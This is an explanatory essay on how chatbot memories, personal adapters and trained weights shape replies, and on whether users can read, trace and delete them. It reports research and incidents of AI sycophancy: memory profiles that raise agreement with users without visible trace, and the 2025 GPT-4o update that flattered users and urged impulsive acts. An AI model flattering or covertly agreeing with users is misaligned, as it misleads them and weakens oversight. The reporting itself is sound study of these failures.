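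Li found a similar weakness in personal adapters. For 20 simulated users, adapters on a small model answered 98.8% of direct questions about the stored facts but only 7.3% of indirect ones, averaged over three runs. The model could name Maya's cardiologist, but it would probably fail if she asked where to go for a heart check-up while visiting her daughter in California. In 49 of 60 cases, the model did worse on indirect questions with the adapter than with no personal facts. Facts written into the lookup table were also hard to combine. The model answered 90.6% of questions correctly when they ended in the words attached to a stored fact, but only 12.9% when it really had to connect two facts.

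These figures come from a model with 1.22 billion weights that had no training in following instructions. Li repeated the adapter test on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion weights and got different results. The adapters made at most 20% of users worse off and raised average accuracy on indirect questions by between 9 and 22 percentage points.

Li thinks the stronger models' own reasoning hid the adapters' inability to reason. But the base models did not contain the users' facts, so reasoning alone could not easily have produced the improvement. The stronger models seem more likely to have used some of the information stored in the adapters, although the adapters may also have helped by getting the models to answer in the expected form.

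Putting the facts in the context did not help the small model much either. When Li gave it exactly the right facts as text, it did worse than the lookup table combined with the shared reasoning adapter. A model that has not learned to reason from personal facts will do badly with them in either place.

### Asking for the opposite

A note and a trained preference may also differ in how easily a user can override them by asking for the opposite. If the writer types "please be warm about this one", that request should override the note. If a trained preference were much harder to override, users would have good reason to care where it was stored.

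Some training is clearly hard to override with instructions. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) reports that models trained to be articulate, knowledgeable and accommodating have trouble following hidden instructions to behave otherwise.

The remedy in that work does not change the weights. The software computes the scores for the next token twice, under the desired instructions and under default ones, and multiplies the difference by a chosen factor. Suppose an instruction raises the score of a critical opening by 1 compared with a praising one, which multiplies the odds of criticism by 2.7. Doubling the difference multiplies the odds by 7.4. The method improved results on a test of instruction-following by up to 8.5 points, so a developer can partly adjust how much influence text has relative to training.

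The "personalization collapse" that Song and colleagues found suggests that personal adapters resist much less than this general training does. The assistant's general manner comes from a great deal of training, while a personal adapter comes from one user's history, so the amount of training may matter more here than storage in weights.

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compares the two places more directly. The researchers told models to give sexist replies and tried to prevent this either by adding an instruction to be fair or by rescaling a small share of the weights. Without either defense, 57.9% of replies were sexist. The instruction reduced this to 30.2% and the weight edit to 24.3%, a difference of only about six points. The comparison covers one kind of behavior, and the edit involved no training, so it is limited evidence about a preference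 learned through practice.

A good test for the writer's case would follow the design of *More Than Just Style* (2026), which sets trained personality preferences against opposing prompts. It compares a trained model given the prompt with the same model without it, and with an untrained model given the same prompt. Suppose the model with the writer's adapter opens with criticism 90% of the time, and a request for warmth reduces this to 50%. The request has had an effect, but if the base model opens with criticism only 5% of the time after the same request, much of the trained preference remains. Repeating the test with a saved note in place of the adapter would show whether the request overrides the note more completely.

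### Kind or degree

Chlon and Huang's theory gives some support to the view that the difference is one of degree. They measure what information is worth to a model by how many bits it saves on new questions, where saving one bit means giving the right answer twice the probability. On average, the same equation holds for information in the context and in the weights:

bits saved = bits stored about the question + correction of the model's prior expectations − bits lost in use

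If an adapter can name Maya's cardiologist but cannot help her find a check-up, it has stored the relevant information but fails to apply it. A chatbot has the same problem when it fails to use a note in its context.

Whether the context or the weights work better also depends on the task and the amount of data. Chlon and Huang trained a small transformer on prediction problems, with a context that held either 8 or 16 examples. When all the examples fit, putting them in the context beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits. When they didn't fit, fine-tuning did better starting at 128 examples for the shorter context and 256 for the longer one. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fine-tuning did better on some passages even though they fit in the context.

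One difference between context and fine-tuning does seem to be a difference in kind. Chlon and Huang describe the effect of context as a weight update that the model recomputes for every question, whereas fine-tuning makes one fixed update. The worked example showed this on a small scale: each new token needed a new patch, and a fixed change to one matrix cannot adjust to each token.

However, a model with fixed weights can still respond differently to different contexts, which is how the distilled copy could criticize a story and be gentle with a eulogy. The fixed update limits the copy only in situations its training has not prepared it for. A developer who puts the writer's preference in an adapter has to anticipate the eulogy, the teenager's essay and the withdrawn request, and provide training that covers them. If the preference is stored in a note instead, a capable model can work out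 how to handle each case as it arises.

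## Can users see what shapes the answers they get?

If the chatbot answers the writer's eulogy with a list of faults, the writer may suspect that an old request caused this and want to check. Under the three-property thesis, how easily the writer can check helps determine whether the influence is an instruction. But inspectability covers knowing what the product has stored, which stored items were used in this reply, and what difference they made, and a product can offer one of these without the others.

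### What users can read

Saved memories are the easiest to read because the software adds the same text to the context that the user sees in the list. In ChatGPT's legacy version, the writer can open the list and find "User wants criticism of drafts with no praise first."

For the newer synthesized profile, users see a summary page instead. According to OpenAI, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. ChatGPT could therefore have a record of the preference about criticism even if the summary doesn't mention it. OpenAI suggests asking the chatbot for more detail, but its answer is also generated text and may omit things too.

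Claude's users can read more of the record, since Anthropic lists every remembered topic in the settings. But when Claude can also search old chats, a detail missing from that list can still affect a reply. The writer could read the topics in a few minutes, but reading several years of conversations would take much longer.

When the user opens the page, Gemini generates its summary, a bulleted list of what Engadget calls "the major details", sorted into categories such as career and interests. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes a much wider range of material, including past chats, "personalised insights" that Gemini generates from them, the user's instructions and connected apps. The writer might find a line about writing fiction in the summary and still not learn which old chat or email affected the reply.

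### Which items went into a reply

In May 2026, OpenAI added a Sources button that appears under some personalized replies in ChatGPT. It can show a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or a connected email. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that it might not show every factor behind an answer, and promised to make it more complete. Its help page still carried that warning in October.

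VentureBeat describes the display as the model's own report of its context, separate from the logs many businesses keep of what their software retrieved. If the two disagree, a business has to decide which to trust. Malcolm Harkins of the security company HiddenLayer told VentureBeat that the feature was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own".

When Claude searches past chats, the search appears in the conversation, and the reply links to the chats it refers to. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar display for saved topics. So the writer could see that Claude had looked up an old chat about short stories, but might not see that a saved topic about feedback had affected the reply.

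Google promises somewhat less for Gemini, saying it "will try to" mention or explain what it used from connected sources. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a "Your saved info" label that usually appears under replies that drew on saved information. Google warns that Gemini sometimes displays the label incorrectly.

A perfect list of sources would answer only part of the writer's question. Software can record exactly what it put into the context, but if it loads a whole profile into every chat, the list for the eulogy would include the writer's milk allergy and favorite bands. The writer wants to know which line changed the reply, and the list wouldn't show that.

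### What difference a note made

A note's effect can be measured by how much it changes the probability of a behavior. If the chatbot opens with the eulogy's faults 90% of the time with the note and 20% without it, the effect is 70 percentage points. Users cannot see these probabilities, but they can compare replies with and without personalization. Google says Gemini's "Try without personalization" option regenerates a personalized reply without the personalization. ChatGPT users can ask the same question in a temporary chat with personalization off.

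Replies vary at random, so one comparison may mislead, and the writer would need to repeat it several times. With the probabilities above, only the personalized reply would open with criticism in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of comparisons. The two replies would open the same way in 26%, and only the unpersonalized reply would open with criticism in the remaining 2%.

These options also remove all the personal information at once. To isolate one note's effect, the writer would have to remove only that note, and even this can fail. If the record also includes "Prefers blunt feedback", deleting either line alone might change nothing, though deleting both would bring back the praise. Thirty notes have more than a billion possible combinations, too many to test.

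Researchers can make such comparisons on a larger scale. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges spend two weeks asking a chatbot their ordinary questions. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, all cases in which the forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?"

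A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o made this judgment, and in a sample of 300 replies it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The models answered without any context, with a student's real conversations, and with a memory profile that the researchers had extracted from those conversations:

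| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

In three models, a profile of a student's studies and habits raised agreement far more than the full conversations it came from. A student who read their own profile would have had little reason to expect this. GPT 5.1 was an exception, so a user cannot predict the effect without knowing which model will use the profile.

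Some of the effect did not depend on facts about the student. When Jain and colleagues filled the context with unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figures are less reliable because that model produced nonsense with many of the long contexts, which the researchers had to exclude.

The memory profile also came with a prompt telling the model to personalize its answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this prompt may have mattered more than the information about the user, though the experiment did not test the two separately. In a commercial chatbot, such a prompt would usually be in the hidden instructions, so a complete list of saved facts might omit the sentence that most increased agreement. Commercial products may also word their prompts differently.

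The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Including their conversations in the context made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model inferred their politics more accurately. Students rated the replies with and without their conversations differently 48% of the time, sometimes even when the model could not describe their politics accurately. Random variation probably explains part of this, but asking a chatbot to describe one's politics may be a poor way to find out whether old chats are affecting its answers. The students could compare the two replies side by side, whereas ordinary users normally see only one.

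### Effects that leave no trace in the text

Users can sometimes tell that their profile has affected an answer. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models profiles of simulated users with ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and preferences. When one simulated user asked about the difference between two measures of national income, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned his background as a retired police officer and compared economic data to crime statistics.

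Agreement was harder to spot. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100, giving lower scores to replies that had moved further toward the user's preferences. Adding a profile lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 55.1 to 0.9 and GPT-5.4's from 76.2 to 10.3. A model also judged whether sycophancy in a reply could be attributed to particular details in the profile. The attribution rate was only 2% for GPT-5.4-mini and 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although profiles had lowered these models' scores from 99.5 to 64.6 and from 99.8 to 59.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the profile made both models more agreeable without its influence being visible in their replies.

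The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that profiles increase agreement. It depends on an AI judge's ability to notice traces, and it comes from the two models that profiles affected least. Those models gave fewer sycophantic replies, so the judge had fewer to attribute to a profile.

Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that a chatbot can stop mentioning a user's profile and still be influenced by it. They told models to consider whether the personal information was necessary before answering. GPT-5.4-mini then stopped adding irrelevant personal details to factual answers altogether. Its score on the sycophancy test rose from 20.3 to 48.0, still far below the 99.5 it had without personal information. The two results come from different questions, so this support is limited.

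A profile can also affect what a reply leaves out. Wang and colleagues collected the options that models suggested in response to 100 requests for advice, then identified which would be useful to each of 50 simulated users. They measured

useful options suggested / all useful options

For one user, a model suggested 6 of 13 useful options, or 46%. Across the 13 models, the average share of useful options suggested ranged from 71% to 87% without personal information and from 34% to 53% with a profile. A novelist who asked for ways to earn money might get good suggestions about editing and never learn that the chatbot would have mentioned teaching to someone else.

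A user who sees "prefers renting to buying" in the profile can still predict which way an answer about housing is likely to lean. When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of replies switched to the opposite side. Whether a model would be sycophantic at all depended less on the person. The researchers took 1,000 questions that had already produced sycophantic replies and tested each with 20 different sets of personal information. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three-quarters of the simulated users got a sycophantic reply.

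### Following a change through the network

Nobody can read a preference from a list of weights as they would read a note. But researchers can run a model before and after a change to its weights and compare the values it computes at every step. Li did this for facts stored in Engram's lookup table, where a gate controls how much of the table's output gets through. After Li stored a fact, the gate at the trigger words rose from 0.02 to 0.99, while the gates at other words stayed at or below 0.04.

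The resulting change pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the stored value. For all 16 facts that Li traced, the calculations at all the other words in the test sentence did not change. Li could therefore identify the word and layer where the stored fact entered the calculation.

By contrast, an adapter trained on one of these facts changed the numbers at every word and every layer, and also affected the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is". In a larger test with 20 simulated users, personal adapters on average more than tripled the model's prediction error on unrelated text, while Engram rows left it almost unchanged. These were small models, and Li found that adapters do less visible harm to stronger ones.

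However, locating a change does not make its contents readable. Li measured how closely each stored value pointed in the direction that favors the correct answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The fastest method of writing a fact scored 0.59, while the methods that recalled facts more accurately scored 0.16 to 0.18. For Maya, the simulated user with the cardiologist, the readable record would be a separate list of triggers and answers, and tracing could confirm that the rows matched it.

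Tracing also shows only where the stored fact enters the reply. Once "Dr. Elena Vasquez" appears, every later word depends on that name as it would on any other text. If the model then recommends a clinic, the trace cannot show how much the stored fact contributed to the recommendation.

Researchers can partly read what an adapter has learned, even though its effects are spread through the network. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on the first few tokens of random text and recorded how the numbers passing between layers differed. When they added this difference to the model's calculations as it wrote, the output resembled the fine-tuning data in format and general content. An AI agent with access to these differences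 identified the training subject better than agents that could only question the models.

The technique worked on models with 1 to 32 billion weights, but much less well when the developers had mixed ordinary text into the training data. It might reveal that the training for the writer's adapter involved harsh comments on fiction. It would be less likely to show whether the rule was "no praise first" or "no praise at all", or whether the rule covered eulogies.

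A more direct approach is to train a model to describe its own changes. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* by training a second adapter on many fine-tuned models whose changes they already knew. When they added this adapter to another fine-tuned model, that model could describe a hidden behavior or summarize what it had learned. These were early demonstrations, and users would have to trust the description, much as ChatGPT's users have to trust a summary of their memories.

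The four ways of storing a preference or fact therefore compare as follows:

| Stored as | Can the user read it? | Can anyone tell when it is active? | Can anyone tell what difference it made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Yes | Yes, if the product shows what it added to the context | By comparing replies with and without it |
| Synthesized profile | Partly, through a summary | Partly, through source displays | By comparison, usually for the whole profile at once |
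| Personal adapter | Not from the weights, but the developer could provide the training dialogues | Yes, whenever the software has loaded it | By comparison; interpretability tools may also reveal the general subject |
| Engram rows | Not from the rows, but the system could provide a list of facts | Yes, from the gate | For a single fact, by tracing where it enters the calculation |

### Hidden instructions and readable weights

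A chatbot's instructions are still instructions when users can't see them. Publishing them would change neither the context nor the weights, so the model would assign the same probabilities to every reply.

The opposite case is a weight edit that someone can read completely. For example, an Engram row might make the model begin with "The main problem is" whenever a message ended with "what do you think?" Its owner could read the trigger and the response in a list, see the gate open, and trace the change to one layer. But if the writer explained that someone else using the account had made the request, the software would still fetch the row the next time those words appeared. Other parts of the model might weaken its effect, but the row itself would respond to the wording, not to whether anyone still wanted criticism. On the uptake account, the row is a trained habit, however well its owner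 understands it.

The criterion also gives strange results if it requires knowing how stored content affects replies. Li could trace a stored fact more precisely than Jain and colleagues could explain why a memory profile made Gemini agree with students. By that measure, the Engram row would be closer to an instruction than a plain sentence in the context would be. A defender of the three-property thesis could avoid this by asking only whether users can read what is stored. But then an adapter that came with its training dialogues would also meet the criterion, even if it affected replies in ways nobody had noticed.

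The defender can fairly reply that inspectability was never meant to settle the question alone, and that it still affects how responsible a user is. If the note about criticism also made the chatbot side with the writer in a family argument, the writer would be much less responsible for that than for an overly harsh reply to a story, because they couldn't have predicted it from the note's wording.

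## Can the influence be removed?

The writer may one day want praise again and delete the note about criticism. The deletion has worked if the chatbot now behaves as it would have if it had never received the note:

P(B | influence added, then removed) = P(B | influence never added)

Suppose B means opening with criticism, which the chatbot does 20% of the time without the note and 90% with it. If the rate returns to 20% after the deletion, the removal is complete. If it only falls to 55%, half the effect remains, because (55 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 0.5.

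The writer cannot make this comparison without a second account that has the same history minus the note, but researchers can create one. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user two versions of one history. In one version, the user told a chatbot a secret code and later deleted the message. In the other, a neutral message took its place. If the model could state the code only in the first version, it must have learned the code from the deleted message.

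### Off switches and deletions

An off switch stops the software from using a record but does not erase it. If the writer turns off Memory in ChatGPT, the past chats remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the writer turns it on again. The chatbot may therefore behave as if the writer had never expressed the preference, but only while the switch is off. If the writer turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI also schedules the memories ChatGPT built from past chats for deletion within 30 days. But OpenAI keeps the chats themselves, so a new profile could include the same preference.

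ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the chatbot less likely to bring something up, but doesn't delete the source. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on AI memory, relatively few systems deal with forgetting. Those that do mostly take a similar approach. They lower a record's priority over time, so the right question can still retrieve it.

In ChatGPT, deleting a saved memory doesn't delete the chat it came from, and vice versa. OpenAI tells users to delete both. Users also have to check archived chats, files and connected apps for the same information. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

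Users can pause Claude's memory, which keeps what is already stored but stops Claude from using it. Conversations during the pause never enter memory. Users can also reset memory, which permanently deletes everything Claude has remembered, including project memories, or delete a single topic. If they delete only a chat, the topics Claude saved from it remain until the user removes them. In Anthropic's older version, a deleted chat dropped out of the profile at the next daily revision. If users delete only the topic, Claude may still find the information by searching the old chat.

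Deleting a past Gemini chat stops it from personalizing later replies. If the information is also in a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app, because either source could supply it again. If a user deletes an email, Gemini's replies may take days to change. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, but detaches them from the account. Those copies can no longer personalize the user's replies, but Google may use them to improve its models.

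### Records made from other records

These rules are complicated because chatbots write new text from old text. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) showed deleted facts coming back in three products. ChatGPT repeated a fact the user had asked it to forget. Microsoft's Copilot repeated a fact after the user had both asked it to forget the fact and removed it from its saved memories. In Gemini, the user deleted the messages that mentioned living in Paris, but later replies in the same chat still revealed the location.

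Ohrimenko therefore defines deleting a message m as removing a whole set of messages:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ that had m in its context

The set contains the message, every reply the model wrote with the message in its context, every reply written with one of those replies in its context, and so on. It includes even replies in which the model ignored the message. ChatGPT's original saved memories would be an extreme case, because the whole list was in every conversation. Deleting the note about criticism would mean deleting every later reply, even the recipes. Ohrimenko's own system reduces the loss by giving the model only the most relevant old messages, so fewer replies depend on each one.

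A user can still have a summary after deleting a message, because the software can rewrite it from the remaining messages. In the main experiment by Saleh and colleagues, the software copied each user's messages into a summary, and the user then deleted a message containing a code. Qwen2.5-7B could still state the code for 68% of 200 simulated users, but for none of those who had never disclosed it. When the software rebuilt the summaries without the deleted messages, the 68% fell to zero.

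This worked because the software had recorded which messages each summary came from. Commercial profiles combine many chats, and users cannot tell whether the companies track the sources. Searching for the deleted words would not be a reliable substitute. In another test, the memory contained the code's three parts in separate records but never the whole code, and three models reassembled it in 62% to 99% of cases.

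Copies also accumulate quickly. In an experiment in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. The same paper found that mem0, a memory program for AI agents, saved the text of a deleted memory in its history table.

A similar problem occurs inside a model during a single chat. As a transformer reads its context, the software saves some intermediate results for each token in a key–value cache so that it does not have to recalculate them. The entries for a token also depend on the tokens before it. Suppose, as a simplification, that each entry is the token's own value plus half the previous entry. Three tokens with values 4, 0 and 2 then have entries 4, 2 and 3. If the software deletes only the first entry, 2 and 3 remain. If it recalculates the entries without the first token, they are 0 and 2. The old entries still include part of the deleted token's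 value, which is why Chlon and Huang require the software to recalculate every entry after a deleted passage.

The same happens with ordinary text when a user turns off Gemini's personalization partway through a chat. Gemini can still use earlier messages, including replies that the user's profile has already shaped. The user would have to start a new chat to get rid of them.

### Forgetting a message and forgetting a fact

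A perfectly rebuilt memory may still reveal what the user wanted to remove. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed 456 invented secrets in long simulated conversations. Ordinary messages elsewhere in each conversation implied the secret. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and dinner records might name the owner's spouse.

The researchers deleted the message that stated each secret, along with everything the system had derived from it. They then gave a model the surviving clues and a multiple-choice question. Across five memory designs and four models, the models answered 85% to 99% of the questions correctly. After the researchers deleted ten more conversation turns, which a model had picked from twenty search results, accuracy was still between 39% and 76%. The models did much worse when they had to find the clues through the system's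 own search. A chatbot that cannot answer a question about a secret may still have enough clues stored to work it out.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the user wanted to undo. The removal was complete for the disclosure itself, because the clues came from elsewhere and a chatbot that had never received the disclosure could also have worked out the secret. But the user probably wanted the chatbot not to know the secret, which would require removing the clues too.

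The writer has the same choice. Deleting the note would remove one sentence but leave three months of complaints about cushioned replies in the chats. A background process could infer the preference from those complaints, as it could have if the writer had never asked for the note.

### Deleting a personal adapter

An adapter can be easier to remove than a note. Removing it takes away its correction, BA, so a layer's output is Wx again, as it would be in the base model. This undoes the training completely as long as nobody has also used the user's data to change W.

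In April 2026, Microsoft researchers Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach published *Separable Expert Architecture*, which describes a system designed around that condition. The base model never changes. All users share four adapters on top of it, for security, code, data and general questions, and a small program chooses how much of each to use for a given question. Everything personal is in a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes for each user. The folder contains a preference for some of the shared adapters over others, a small personal LoRA adapter, and steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that the software adds to the model's calculations to change its style. To remove a user, the company deletes the folder.

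The researchers tested the design on two models, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with four synthetic users: a security expert, a casual coder, a data analyst and a general user. To check removal, they ran the system without loading a user's folder and compared the replies with stored replies from the unpersonalized system. They measured how much token frequencies differed, with 0 meaning no difference. Because replies vary at random, two sets of unpersonalized replies differed by about 0.15. A check passed if the difference was at most twice that. Phi passed 81.9% of 476 checks and Llama 89.2% of 490.

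These percentages depend heavily on where the researchers set the limit, and they do not mean that 11% to 18% of the personal influence remained. With a limit of 1.5 times the random variation, the models would have passed only 51% and 60% of the checks, and with a limit of three times, they would have passed 97% and 99%.

Schneider and colleagues attribute the failures to chance, since the folder was not loaded and the shared weights had never changed. Their figures don't support their description of the passes and failures as two separate groups with nothing in between. The supposed gap is at about 0.30, which is where they set the limit, and most failures were only slightly above it. But chance would produce a gradual spread like this, so the figures fit their main explanation better than two separate groups would.

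It is still unclear why the average difference from the stored replies was about 0.21, more than the 0.15 between two unpersonalized sets. The stored set may have contained fewer or shorter replies, which would make the comparison noisier. A software fault that left part of a folder in use could also raise the figure. Running the same check for users who had never had a folder would help to settle this. If they failed it equally often, personal data would not be the cause.

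Either way, the case for complete removal rests on the design, and the check mainly guards against software mistakes. It cannot detect copies of the writer's folder. A thief who had taken one could load it into another instance of the same open model, even after the original was deleted.

Deleting the folder also removes all of a user's preferences at once. To remove only the request for criticism, the company would have to train a new adapter on everything else. The overnight system that Dennis and colleagues proposed could do this fairly easily, because it trains a fresh adapter from the accumulated facts after every round. But if the company deleted only the adapter and left the fact about criticism on the list, the next night's training would restore the preference.

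### Taking data out of shared weights

Once a company has used the writer's thumbs-down ratings to train shared weights, their effect isn't stored in a separate folder that the company could delete. The company can't subtract the effect either, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

Suppose one weight starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway toward the value that best fits one user's data. That value is 4 for the writer's data, so the first step moves the weight to 2. It is 6 for another user's data, so the second step moves the weight to 4. Without the writer, the other user's step would have moved the weight from 0 to 3. Subtracting the writer's step of 2 from the final weight gives 2 instead of 3, because the writer's data also reduced the other user's step from 3 to 2.

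The reliable method, called exact unlearning, is to retrain the model from scratch without the writer's data. For a large model, this takes far too much computation to do for each request. Another version reduces the computation by dividing the data into separate groups, training a model on each and combining their outputs. With 20 equal groups, the company would retrain only the model whose group contains the writer's data, using about a twentieth of the computation. But it must keep all the training data and many models. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) describes this as impractical on a large scale.

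Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights to imitate that result. One method reverses the usual training rule, so that the model becomes worse at predicting the unwanted data. Others continue training on the remaining data or set selected weights to zero. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the formal standard for judging the result:

Pr(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in S) + ζ

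The same must hold with the two models swapped. Here S is any set of possible weights. The standard uses probabilities because training is partly random, so even two retraining runs on the same data would give different weights. If ε and ζ are both 0, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and ζ is 0, any set of weights can be at most about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

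Most practical methods come with no such guarantee, and some only hide what the model has learned. The same researchers used several methods to remove one category of pictures from an image classifier, then made small changes to its weights. After most of the methods, the classifier recovered the category in a way that a properly retrained model did not. Continued training on the remaining pictures held up best. They also found this "shallow" forgetting in language tasks. Companies keep updating their chatbots' models, so a preference that had disappeared in a test might come back after later training.

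Users have no good way to check whether their influence has been removed. The model runs on the company's servers, and *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another, so a company could publish only the test it passed. A cryptographic proof designed by Maheri and colleagues offers some help. It shows that a device has made an agreed change to its personal model, without revealing the model or the owner's data, but it doesn't show whether the change removed everything it should have.

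Even successful unlearning might not be enough for a chatbot with a memory. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that information removed from the weights may still be in stored memories, or the system may find it again with a search tool. A company could remove every trace of the writer's preference from its model's weights and then put the old note back into the next chat.

### What data protection authorities require

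The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent a company relied on. A saved memory linked to the user's account is clearly personal data. Authorities have found it harder to say whether a model's weights are personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. On that view, people can exercise their data rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining the data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Authorities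 may order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase data or, where that is proportionate, the whole model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

A personal adapter that can recall facts about its owner would probably fail the Board's test, since recalling those facts is its purpose. The company could then comply with a request by deleting the adapter and the text it was trained on. But nobody could plausibly extract the writer's few ratings from a model trained on millions, so that model might count as anonymous even though those few had moved it slightly toward blunter replies. It could pass the Board's test, which concerns whether someone can recover the data, and still fail the comparison at the start of this section, which concerns whether the data still affect behavior.

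### Restoring an earlier model

Companies keep earlier versions of their models, known as checkpoints, and can put one back into service within a day or so, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. This complicates the three-property thesis. If reversibility helps make an influence an instruction, then training seems to become more like instruction whenever the company has kept an earlier checkpoint.

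A defender can reply that the user must be able to reverse the influence, and the writer cannot restore a checkpoint. A rollback also differs from removing one person's influence. In the example with a single weight, restoring the version from before the writer's data gives 0, while training without the writer gives 3, because the rollback also discards the other user's contribution. If a company unlearned someone's data on Tuesday and restored Monday's model on Wednesday, the rollback would bring back the data's influence.

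With these two distinctions, the ways of storing a preference compare as follows:

| Stored as | Can the user remove it? | Can one preference go without the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Yes, though copies may remain in chats and profiles | Yes |
| Synthesized profile | Partly, by correcting it and deleting its sources | Yes, if the software rebuilds the profile without them |
| Personal adapter | Only if the provider offers a delete button | Yes, by training a new adapter without it |
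| Shared weights | No | Only through retraining or unlearning; a rollback removes other changes too |

Requiring that users can remove one preference at a time excludes ordinary training from the category of instructions, but not a personal adapter that is retrained overnight when the user deletes a preference. The adapter may even be more reversible than a note saved in chat memory, because deleting the adapter restores the base model exactly, while a deleted note may survive in a profile, an old chat or a backup. If reversibility determined how far something was an instruction, trained weights could count as more of an instruction than a sentence the user had dictated.

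How much removal the writer needs also depends on what the chatbot has stored. Someone who regrets mentioning a diagnosis wants it erased, but someone who has changed their mind about criticism only wants the criticism to stop. People often withdraw instructions without destroying the record of them, so a new line reading "User no longer wants criticism first" could be enough for the writer, even with the old request still in the chat history.

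## Whose conversations change?

The writer's request for criticism without praise could spread to other conversations, changing what strangers hear about their own stories or what the writer hears about a eulogy or a quarrel with a sister. The scope of an influence is the set of conversations it changes. Per-user scope requires this set to contain only the user's own conversations. It doesn't limit how many of them change, so a private influence can still affect far more conversations than the user wanted.

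### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, users' ratings helped change ChatGPT even for people who had never rated a reply. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on April 24 and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

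The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while a signal based on ratings scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the honest reply scores 0.4 higher. If the two signals count equally, both replies average 0.75, and giving the ratings any more weight makes training favor the flattering one. OpenAI has not published how it actually weights the two signals.

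OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery specifically, and OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it also relied partly on thumbs ratings. If ratings favor agreeable answers, they will make a flattering model look good in a trial, just as they reward it in training.

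OpenAI had seen cases where memory contributed to "exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but it had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it". So a stored profile may have made the flattery worse for some users, in addition to the change in the weights that affected everyone. OpenAI did not estimate how large either effect was.

The first repair also reached everyone, although it changed only text. That Sunday night, OpenAI rewrote the hidden instructions that went into the context of users' chats. Over the next day it restored the older weights, and this affected the same people as the change to the text.

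### Flattery through training and through a profile

Later research looked for the sources of flattery in both training and context. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, where a reply endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correction. An AI grader made these judgments and agreed with the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 test replies.

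They began with three collections of human choices between two chatbot replies. For each pair, they compared how strongly the replies validated what the user had said. In HH-RLHF, a collection that Anthropic released, the preferred reply was more validating in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

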